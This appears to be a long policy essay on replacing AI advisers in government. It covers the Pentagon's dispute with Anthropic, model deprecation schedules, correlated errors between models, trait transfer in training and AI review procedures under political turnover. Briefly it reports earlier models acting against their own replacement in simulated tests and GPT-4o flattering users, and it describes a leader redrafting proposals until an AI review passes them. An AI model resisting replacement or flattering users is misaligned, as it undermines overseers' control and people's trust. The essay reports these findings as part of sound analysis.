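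The department later signed contracts with Google and xAI as well. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of anyone's opinion of Anthropic, because the lead among AI companies changes every month and the department could have been stuck with a model that had fallen behind. Relying on one model is also a fair explanation for the delay, since the department could have moved at least the simpler work much sooner if a second model had already been running on the classified systems in February.

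Michael also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, the contractor who called Claude the best had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since the models changed in the six months between their remarks. But neither man offered any measurements, and a technology chief who has just replaced a product is unlikely to say publicly that the new one is worse.

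One official told Vincent they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email. Those limits would have slowed work with Claude too, so this isn't a fair comparison between Claude and its successors.

### Two courts on a supplier's power

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results, partly because they considered different kinds of power a supplier might have over a model.

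The department's case originally relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after installing it in a national security system. The government had given up most of that argument by the time Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August, and both sides accepted that Anthropic has no such access. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that produces them can't block or change an answer. Anthropic also can't watch how the department uses the model. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so nothing in the software would have stopped the department from breaking them.

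Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation went beyond what the law behind it allowed. But she wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI vendor. Her ruling struck down the penalties that Hegseth and Trump had added to the dismissal, such as the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, without requiring the department to keep using Claude.

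The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought having a court manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company.

On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to the Reuters report *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). The law the majority applied covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to Anthropic's later petition, as described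 in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA), the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier's good intentions make no difference.

The rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the law. Lin found that Anthropic could do nothing to Claude after delivery, while the majority in Washington worried about what a company builds into a model before delivery. A provider that cannot change a model after delivery may still have trained it to refuse certain requests. If the software refuses an order at a bad moment, a commander will hardly care whether the provider intended sabotage or was acting on principle.

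This argument is weak because it applies to every provider. They all train their models to behave in some ways and not in others, and nobody can fully predict the results. During the May hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Anthropic objects in its petition that the majority's reading makes almost every government contractor a potential supply chain risk.

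The government also had little evidence of Claude failing when officials needed it. Its main example was from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three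 major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The remaining lawsuit is about how much a government may punish a supplier it has already dropped. A victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back to the Pentagon. In October, Michael said Claude's return was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

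The punishment affects how other providers see the threat of dismissal, because they were watching. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it did not give in, and when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, CNBC put its value at almost $2 trillion. A provider with that much other business can withstand losing even the Pentagon. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have accepted the clause.

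### Agencies that used Claude as a chatbot

Agencies that used Claude mainly as a chatbot should show how fast an institution can drop a simpler AI system. Such moves should be quick, since the health department managed without Claude during the ban and Kim found that simple applications need only a few new lines of code.

However, few of these agencies had to finish replacing Claude. By April, a court had stopped the administration from enforcing the wider ban, and MeriTalk reported that agencies outside the Pentagon could keep working with Anthropic during the lawsuits. Some had done little to comply, and Lin ruled for several agencies on certain claims because they had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters in March that the agency planned to delay switching in the hope of a settlement. The health department went back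 to using Claude.

These cases suggest that an office can switch off a chatbot quickly and keep working without it for a while, but they don't show how quickly a civilian agency could permanently replace one. They also can't be fairly compared with the Pentagon's 220 days, because the changeovers lack clear start and end dates.

### How much of the delay was lock-in?

Kahn concluded from the seven months that AI systems are "not just plug and play" once an institution has integrated them. Her conclusion fits the work on Maven, but some of the delay had other causes. Staff who expected a settlement had good reason to wait, and the lawsuits kept them hoping for one. The war also made every change riskier. In peacetime, a department that wanted to leave and had no prospect of going back might have finished sooner.

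Most institutions would have found other parts of the process harder. The Pentagon had an order from the president, a very large budget and rival companies eager for its business. A state benefits office would have none of these, though its system would probably be simpler and its security reviews shorter.

The case also suggests that a leader may replace an adviser even when no better one is available. Many users thought Claude was the best model available, and Hegseth had praised it. He expected to gain control over how the department could use its AI, and he was willing to accept a worse model, at least for a time, to get it. In the formula for tolerated loss, the monthly gain g therefore has to include the terms on which an adviser works as well as the quality of its advice. The switching cost S was probably large, but there is no public figure for the lost working time, the rebuilding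 of Maven or the new security reviews, so nobody can check whether the decision was worth it.

By the strict definition, the department escaped lock-in, because switching costs did not keep it with Claude permanently. But those costs helped keep it using Claude for seven months, much longer than any White House aide stays after being dismissed. During that time, which included a war, the department officially considered Claude a threat to national security.

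The department also never tried to give up AI advice. Some tasks went back to Excel, but the work as a whole moved to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. At the September conference where Michael reported his 90%, another official told Vincent that, under a new rule, nobody on the official's team may bring work into the office without first running it through AI at least once.

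## Is a new model version a new adviser?

Anthropic retired eight versions of Claude in 2026. When a provider retires a version, even satisfied customers have to switch to something else. If each new version counts as a new adviser, offices that use AI already change advisers faster than the White House does, and nobody needs to worry about an AI adviser outlasting several ministers. But if a new version is largely the same adviser, a department could use eight versions in a decade and still get the same advice.

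### How long a version lasts

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released version. The autumn 2024 version of the document gave the minimum as six months, with a footnote, but Anthropic retired Claude 1 that November after only 63 days' notice. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires shorter notice.

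The table shows this for six versions. It measures each version's lifespan from the date in its technical name, which can be slightly earlier than its release date.

| Version | Dated | Notice | End date | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 61 days | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 61 days | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 60 days | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |
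| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o (last version) | 20 November 2024 | 3 months | 14 January 2027 | 26 months |

OpenAI gives GPT-4o half the notice it promises for its main models and doesn't explain why in its schedule. An FBI director's ten-year term would span between eight and nine versions if each lasted 14 months.

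These dates apply to the API, which customers' own software uses to send requests to a model. Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Claude, sets its own dates. Staff who use the ChatGPT app can lose a version much sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1, dated November 2025, left the app on 11 March 2026. It stays in the API until April 2027. Large organisations can keep some older models in the app for a "limited transition period", according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

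New versions arrive even faster than old ones are retired. According to the community-run list at endoflife.date, GPT-6.1 Sol was released on 29 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks later. At that pace, an office that adopted every release and tested its work for a month before each move would spend more than half its time testing, so most offices will probably skip some releases.

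### What stays the same and what changes

The contract, the stored data and the software connections normally survive a change of model version, as do most of the aims that the company trains its models to pursue. The tools around a model are less dependable. OpenAI scheduled three such tools to close on 30 November 2026: a store for reusable prompts, a service for testing models and a tool for building agents. An office that had kept its prompts and tests there had to move them even if it was staying with OpenAI.

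Switching models is harder for customers who use fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuned version shuts down with the model it was built on, and from 6 January 2027 OpenAI will also stop letting customers create new fine-tuned versions through its self-service system. In the GitHub data on withdrawn models, fine-tuned applications already needed by far the most new code. OpenAI's customers will also have to find another way to fine-tune the replacement.

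A new version may judge a case differently, refuse requests that its predecessor accepted or, as Xu and Wu found, make new mistakes even when it is better on average. Anthropic has a help article on adapting to a new model's changed character, which suggests that enough users notice the change to need guidance.

For a leader who wants a new adviser, a new model version counts as one to the extent that its errors and leanings are independent of the old version's. Suppose both versions get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the new version will repeat 10% of the old one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the chance that the new version repeats a given mistake is 0.1 + 0.9*r*.

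| Correlation between errors | Chance of repeating the old adviser's mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.24 | 32% |
| 0.38 | 44% |
| 1 | 100% |

The two middle correlations are close to measured ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, compared two graders that had the same base model (the general model that further training builds on) and the same further training, but different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A provider changes much more than the random starting point between versions, so real successors may be less alike than these two graders.

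A new version can also be better than its predecessor without being independent of it. If it corrects half of its predecessor's mistakes and adds none of its own, every mistake it still makes is one its predecessor also made. By this test it is hardly a new adviser, but it should please a minister who had complained about mistakes much more than one who distrusted the old version's outlook.

### What passes from one version to the next

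New versions sometimes inherit a great deal from old ones because the provider builds one on top of another. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, appears to build on its text-only Llama 3.1 70B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when both models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time. An office that switched from the text-only model to the newer one would have gained an adviser that could read images, but on questions the new model still got wrong, it would nearly always have given the same wrong answer as before.

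A new model can also inherit traits from an older one through training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that human labelling is slow and expensive, which gives developers an incentive to let existing models produce some of the examples that new ones learn from. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such examples can carry traits that nobody can see in them. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, removed anything that was not a number, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, as two versions from one provider may well do.

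Later work suggests that this kind of inheritance is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more animals and different kinds of training. The effect appeared with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one test with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the student normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. A trait that disappears when one sentence changes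 is unlikely to survive several years of new releases. However, the original experiments also worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so the result for small open models may not apply to large commercial ones.

Providers deliberately pass on some traits from one version to the next. OpenAI worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to users who missed GPT-4o's warmth. A company that wants customers to accept a new version has good commercial reasons to make it feel like the old one.

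Multiple-choice tests reveal little about a model's political leanings, because questions such as how far to raise a fuel tax have no answer key. A ministry concerned about those leanings could ask the old and new versions the same fifty contested questions and compare their recommendations. If both lean the same way on 45 of them, the new version has not changed the political slant of the advice much. The two versions may still agree because they are following good evidence, as any competent adviser would, and not because they share a political leaning.

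### Whether another provider offers a second opinion

A leader can change providers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced one with three. But models from different companies also share many of their mistakes, so the new models may not offer a different view.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a collection of test results from Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

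Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, sharing a developer mattered more than accuracy did. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

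Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their CAPA score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

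"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applies CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. It sorts the models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model only with models from other developers in its own group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If this continues, the best available replacement for an AI adviser will tend to be the one most likely to repeat its mistakes.

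Providers have since replaced most of the models behind both sets of results. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, on ten benchmarks, and asked every question five times. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. They then subtracted the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum.

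To predict which pairs of models would fail together, the researchers collected 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much shorter two models' answers became when a file-compression program compressed them together. Texts that share patterns compress well as a pair. The score for failing together was 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike, about half as high but still above chance. Similarity in meaning did not predict failing together, as the corresponding scores were 0.141 and 0.139. An official who finds that two models' reports make different points therefore can't conclude that their mistakes will differ too.

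These scores may look low because they leave out a large part of the problem. Some wrong answers are so plausible that most models give them, and Tieman and Markou include this overlap in their calculation of chance agreement. That makes sense for identifying pairs of models that are unusually alike, but a minister who wants to know whether a new provider's model will repeat the old mistakes should count those common wrong answers too.

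Forecasting is closer to what advisers do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise".

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Even perfect forecasters share errors on yes-or-no events. Two people who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will be off by the same amount in the same direction every time, though neither has made a mistake. The human range also comes from a 2014 paper, which may not have used comparable questions. Still, the correlations are high enough that a leader who asked all three models would have learned little more than from asking one.

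*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite for two of the same providers. It compared how far several models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the models deviated in nearly the same places, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. So the most capable models are not always the most alike, and how alike they are may depend on the kind of work. An office could check by collecting questions that its present adviser got wrong and putting them to the candidates to replace it.

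A ministry should not use its present AI adviser to grade possible replacements. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of others and found that each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of such questions. A ministry that let its old adviser choose the next one would therefore tend to get a model that makes similar mistakes.

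Shared errors also matter when institutions use different models and each assumes the others provide a check. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and human recruiters would have turned many down too. But a town whose grant request fails at one ministry may have less chance at a second than it expects, even if the two use models from different providers.

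A leader who changes provider to get better advice should therefore expect a smaller improvement than she might infer from the number of companies. In the formula for tolerated loss, shared errors reduce the monthly gain *g*, so she puts up with her present adviser for longer. Shared errors matter much less if she objects to something other than the advice. Hegseth wanted different contract terms, which he could get even from a company whose models made the same mistakes as Claude.

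Human advisers are not fully independent of one another either. Two economists who went to the same university and read the same journals may misjudge the same recession. But a minister can look for someone with an unusual background, such as a trade unionist or a retired hospital manager, whereas the companies that make the leading models train them on overlapping material and compete on many of the same tests.

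### When the provider withdraws a model

A president decides when a chief of staff leaves, but the provider of an AI adviser usually decides when to withdraw it, unless the contract specifies otherwise. The provider's decision affects every customer at once.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. So many users objected that the company brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

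On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February, fifteen days later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity, because people without a subscription could not choose it. This time OpenAI did not restore the model, although API customers could keep using it for another eleven months.

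The protest therefore gained GPT-4o's users about six months. It also weakens the claim that an AI system has no allies to defend it. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. A courtier who flatters a king can hope for the same protection, but GPT-4o didn't need to plan anything. People liked it and complained when it went, much as some Pentagon staff resisted losing Claude. The users' complaints delayed a company that was free to ignore them. Such complaints would presumably carry more weight with a minister who worked with the people complaining every day.

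Anthropic admits in its retirement schedule that when it withdraws a model, users who value that version have to give it up, researchers can no longer study it, and there are risks to safety and possibly to the model's welfare. One safety concern is that earlier models acted against their own replacement in some simulated tests. Developers have reported this much less often in newer models, though good behaviour in a test is only partial evidence of how a model would behave in real use.

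Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. It went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. It interviewed the model about its retirement, kept it available to all paying subscribers of its chat service, and offers API access on request. It has not promised to do the same for every version.

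An AI adviser's departure is less final than a person's if its weights are preserved, since the provider could in principle bring back exactly the same adviser ten years later. That would help an inquiry into why a department had received certain advice. But an office that relies on the model still loses its adviser as soon as the model is retired, because requests to a retired model fail.

### When the provider drops the customer

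Sometimes a provider stops selling a model to one customer but keeps it in service for others. In August 2026, the rocket company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular tool for writing software that offered models from several providers. SpaceX belongs to Elon Musk, who had been in a dispute with OpenAI for years and also owned one of its competitors, xAI. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for.

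In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, another Musk company, of breaking an earlier contract, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. Until the cutoff, Cursor's users could keep using the models they had but would get no new ones.

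The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the newest ones, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on how customers could use the models. Neither company published the price.

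OpenAI did not explain why it had changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product that had just cost it $60 billion. If either guess is right, the two companies depended on each other. A large customer has some protection because the provider also loses money by dropping it. A small agency that spends a few thousand dollars a month would have much less protection.

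Cursor was in a better position than an office with a single provider, because its users could have switched to another company's model inside the same program. Still, those users spent more than three months not knowing whether they would have to, though they had broken no terms and had no part in the quarrel. A government office that gets its AI adviser through another company's software, as the Pentagon did with Claude in Maven, could lose it in the same way if someone the provider distrusts buys the software company.

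## What passes from one leader to the next when the AI adviser stays?

In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long anyone could serve in their legislatures. Experienced lawmakers had to leave, while the governor's officials, legislative staff and lobbyists could stay. The results give some idea of who gains when leaders change but the people who inform them stay.

### Legislators who leave and officials who stay

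Courts or legislatures cancelled the term limits in six of the states. In 11 others, the limits began to bar sitting members from re-election from 1996 onward, and the last four states were due to follow by 2010. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states, which let the researchers compare states where limits had taken effect with states that had none.

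The term limits had almost no effect on what kind of people won seats, but they shifted influence over legislation from majority party leaders and committee chairs to governors and the state bureaucracy. A committee chair who has handled the transport budget for twelve years, for example, can tell when the highways department has padded an estimate, while a chair in her second year probably can't. Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* adds that many term-limited legislators are looking for their next job, which also weakens them against the executive.

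Budgets offer evidence that doesn't rely on legislators' self-reports. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006) describes four case studies in which legislators made many fewer changes to governors' budgets after term limits took effect. Thad Kousser's book *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) also found that limits weakened legislatures in budget negotiations with governors.

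The evidence on lobbyists and staff is less settled. The study that Pew describes found that lobbyists gained influence, but Carey and colleagues name only governors and the bureaucracy in their summary of who gained. Three of them, Carey, Niemi and Powell, thought in an earlier book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, that power was moving to governors and "possibly legislative staffers". Term limits could raise or lower lobbyists' influence, because a lobbyist knows more than a new legislator but loses the friends he has spent years making.

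States did not adopt term limits at random, so some of the differences may predate the limits. *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (Moncrief, Niemi and Powell, 2004) found that the effect of limits on turnover depended on their length and on what other offices a legislator could run for. Still, the finding about governors appears in both the survey and the budget studies.

An AI adviser resembles the state bureaucracy in that it stays when leaders change and has the files. A governor uses a legislator's ignorance to pass a programme, but an AI adviser need not have goals of its own. If it has a long memory, it gives influence to whoever shaped that memory, who could be the previous minister, the officials who maintain the system or the provider.

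### Why a newcomer keeps what she inherits

The formula for tolerated loss implies that a leader should replace a poor adviser as early as possible, when she has the most time left to benefit. But she can't tell then whether the adviser is poor.

Suppose a new minister will serve for two years and inherits an AI adviser that is 30% worse than the best alternative. Switching would cost as much as six months of good advice is worth. On her first day she should replace the adviser, because with 24 months left, switching is worthwhile if the shortfall is more than 25%. If she takes a year to notice the problem, only 12 months remain and the threshold rises to 50%, so she should keep the adviser.

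Replacing the system would also leave her without it during her first months, when she most needs help understanding the files. And she may never think of it as her predecessor's adviser. A new leader usually knows which aides were close to the last one and can let them go for that reason alone, but she is more likely to see software that came with the office as part of its equipment.

### What the system carries over

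If the finance minister from the start of this comparison loses an election, her AI adviser will still hold several kinds of material. How the ministry set up the system determines who can read or change each kind. The table shows one plausible arrangement.

| What stays | What it does for the new minister | Who can read it | Who can reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past questions and drafts | Shows what her predecessor worried about and planned | Permanent officials, and perhaps her own office | Officials, within the rules on keeping records |
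| Saved instructions | Shapes every new answer | The staff who wrote or maintain them | The same staff, in minutes, if they know the instructions exist |
| Rules for ranking requests | Determines what reaches her desk | Technical staff or a contractor | The same people, after testing |
| Records of what was approved | Supplies precedents | Officials and auditors | Nobody should delete them, but the system can stop using them |
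| Fine-tuned model weights | Builds past choices into new advice | Nobody can read them directly | Whoever can retrain the model or return to the original |

The last two rows show that an institution can keep a record without letting it guide new advice. An inquiry in ten years may need to know which requests the old minister approved, but the new minister's adviser doesn't have to treat those approvals as a pattern to follow.

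The ranking rules are the easiest part to overlook. Suppose the old minister told the system to favour requests that create construction jobs, and her successor won the election by promising to repair hospitals. The system still picks 40 of the 400 spending requests for a closer look, and most of them are for roads. The new minister can read all 40 and find nothing wrong, because the requests she would have preferred are among the other 360.

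She could find out by having an analyst read a random sample of 30 rejected requests, which would take a little over two weeks at three hours each. If one in ten of the rejected requests is something she would have wanted to see, the sample has about a 96% chance of containing at least one of them. But she won't order the check unless she already suspects a problem, and the ministry still needs an analyst who can read the requests without the system.

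### What continuity is worth

Some of this inheritance is valuable, especially when a successor has only a weekend to prepare, as Susie Wiles's did. A new minister can use a system with a well-kept archive to find out within a minute why the department turned down a bridge three years ago, as long as someone recorded the reason. The ministry loses fewer files, and a handover no longer depends on whether the person leaving is willing to help. Scores fell in the Brazilian schools after a change of party, which suggests that continuity can matter a good deal, although nobody has tested whether an AI system would have prevented the fall.

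A shared memory can also reduce a leader's dependence on people who stay. A long-serving cabinet secretary can't steer a new minister as easily if the minister can search the record of meetings the secretary attended. Term-limited legislators might benefit even more. A first-year committee chair whose AI adviser holds twelve years of transport budgets could spot a padded estimate and recover some of the influence that term limits gave to governors. This would work only if the legislature controlled its own system, because an adviser that the governor's office set up might leave out comparisons that embarrass the governor.

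The archive also contains only what people are willing to write in it. A minister who expects her opponents to read her questions after the next election may stop asking awkward ones.

### Which papers a new minister may read

British governments have long protected that kind of candour. In January 1980, Margaret Thatcher published the guidance that officials follow when the government changes. It appears in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, under the title *Cabinet papers*. A minister in a new government is not allowed to see what a predecessor from a different party wrote, unless it is already public. Officials may also have to withhold the advice they gave that predecessor, even if it doesn't reveal the predecessor's views. The main aim is to save former ministers from political embarrassment.

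The guidance accepts that departments can't start afresh after every election, and gives foreign policy as the classic example of work that must continue. Officials therefore use their discretion, and may give the new minister a general account of existing policy, or summarise a dispute and the department's response without showing her the papers. If they decide to show her a paper, they may consult the former minister first as a courtesy. Former ministers can look again at papers they saw in office but can't keep them, according to Hansard's *Government papers disclosure*.

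The convention has lasted. A minister told Parliament that his department had followed it since the 1997 change of government (Hansard, 1999). Lord Glenarthur, a former health minister, later told the Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how British patients came to receive contaminated blood, that it was still in force.

New Zealand gives new ministers more access to a previous government's records. By convention, they may read its Cabinet records if they keep them confidential, according to *Access to information of a previous administration* (2023), a circular from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The reason is that government is a continuing process and ministers should be able to follow precedent. They have no automatic right to the briefings that agencies prepared for their predecessors.

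The US Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property and gives the National Archives custody of them when the president leaves office. The outgoing president can restrict access to some of them, including confidential advice, for up to twelve years, but a later president can request records that are needed for current business and not available elsewhere. Government departments come under a different law and keep their own files, so a new department secretary inherits far more records than a new president does.

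The British and American rules predate AI advisers by decades and are awkward to apply to an AI system's logs. A question a minister types into a chatbot is fairly clearly her own writing, so the British convention should keep it from a successor of another party. The system's answer looks much like official advice. A White House aide's exchanges with an AI adviser seem to count as presidential records if they are part of official work.

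Saved instructions and ranking rules fit these categories badly. They reveal what the old minister wanted, which is a reason to keep them from her successor. But they also stay in effect after the old minister leaves, and the new one can't correct a rule she isn't allowed to see. A summary, which the British guidance already permits for paper files, might be enough if it described what the rule does without quoting the old minister's reasons.

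The British convention also relies on officials who have long memories and know when to keep quiet. An AI system that searches the whole archive might paraphrase a former minister's private note in answer to an innocent question about a bridge. To prevent this, a department would have to close the former minister's files to searches by the new minister's office while leaving them open to permanent officials. Those officials could then search records that the new minister could not, which would increase their advantage over her just as she arrived. The New Zealand rule reduces that advantage for Cabinet records, but it also reduces candour somewhat.

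### A successor who learns what passes

A new minister who learns too little about the system she inherits may follow her predecessor's priorities by accident. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a three-stage mathematical model to examine the opposite concern, a leader who learns too much.

A new leader inherits safeguards, among other things, and these take years to build. Some limit how many versions of a proposal a leader can submit for review. Others separate the people who review proposals from those who carry them out, or help courts and oversight bodies reverse a harmful decision quickly.

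The government then adopts AI procedures, usually to save money or time. An AI model might judge that a proposed decision is 83% likely to comply with the law. Officials can't act on that score alone, so the agency needs rules for when to pass or flag a proposal, and records that justify each decision. These rules have to become more rigid as the agency gives the system more work, because staff can review a smaller share of the cases. If they can examine 1,000 doubtful cases a day, they can review a fifth of 5,000 cases but only a fiftieth of 50,000.

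Finally, a new leader inherits the procedures. Peterson uses the term "alignment surface" for the line between proposals that pass the review and those it flags. He does not mean alignment in the usual AI-safety sense of making a system pursue the right aims. Because the line is stable, someone in the government can learn where it is by submitting a proposal and rewording it until it passes.

Suppose a leader wants to use a licensing agency against his opponents. In an ordinary agency, he has to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a newspaper. With the AI procedure, he can keep redrafting his proposal. If each draft has a 2% chance of passing review and doing lasting damage, five drafts give him about a 10% chance of success and fifty give him 64%. This is why limits on repeated attempts matter so much in the model.

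Peterson also considers open abuse, where the leader breaks the rules and hopes to get away with it. Standardised procedures make this harder because auditors and courts can see the violation, but they make abuse within the rules easier. If *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds and *p* is the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *F*₀)(1 − *p*). In his simplest version, *p* = 1 − exp(−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*)), where *x* is the share of decisions that go through the system, *s* is how standardised the review is, *μ*₀ is the risk that exists without the system, and *η* is larger when safeguards are weaker.

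The table uses invented numbers, with every decision going through the system, *μ*₀ = 0 and *η* = 0.5.

| Standardisation *s* | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 22% | 34% |
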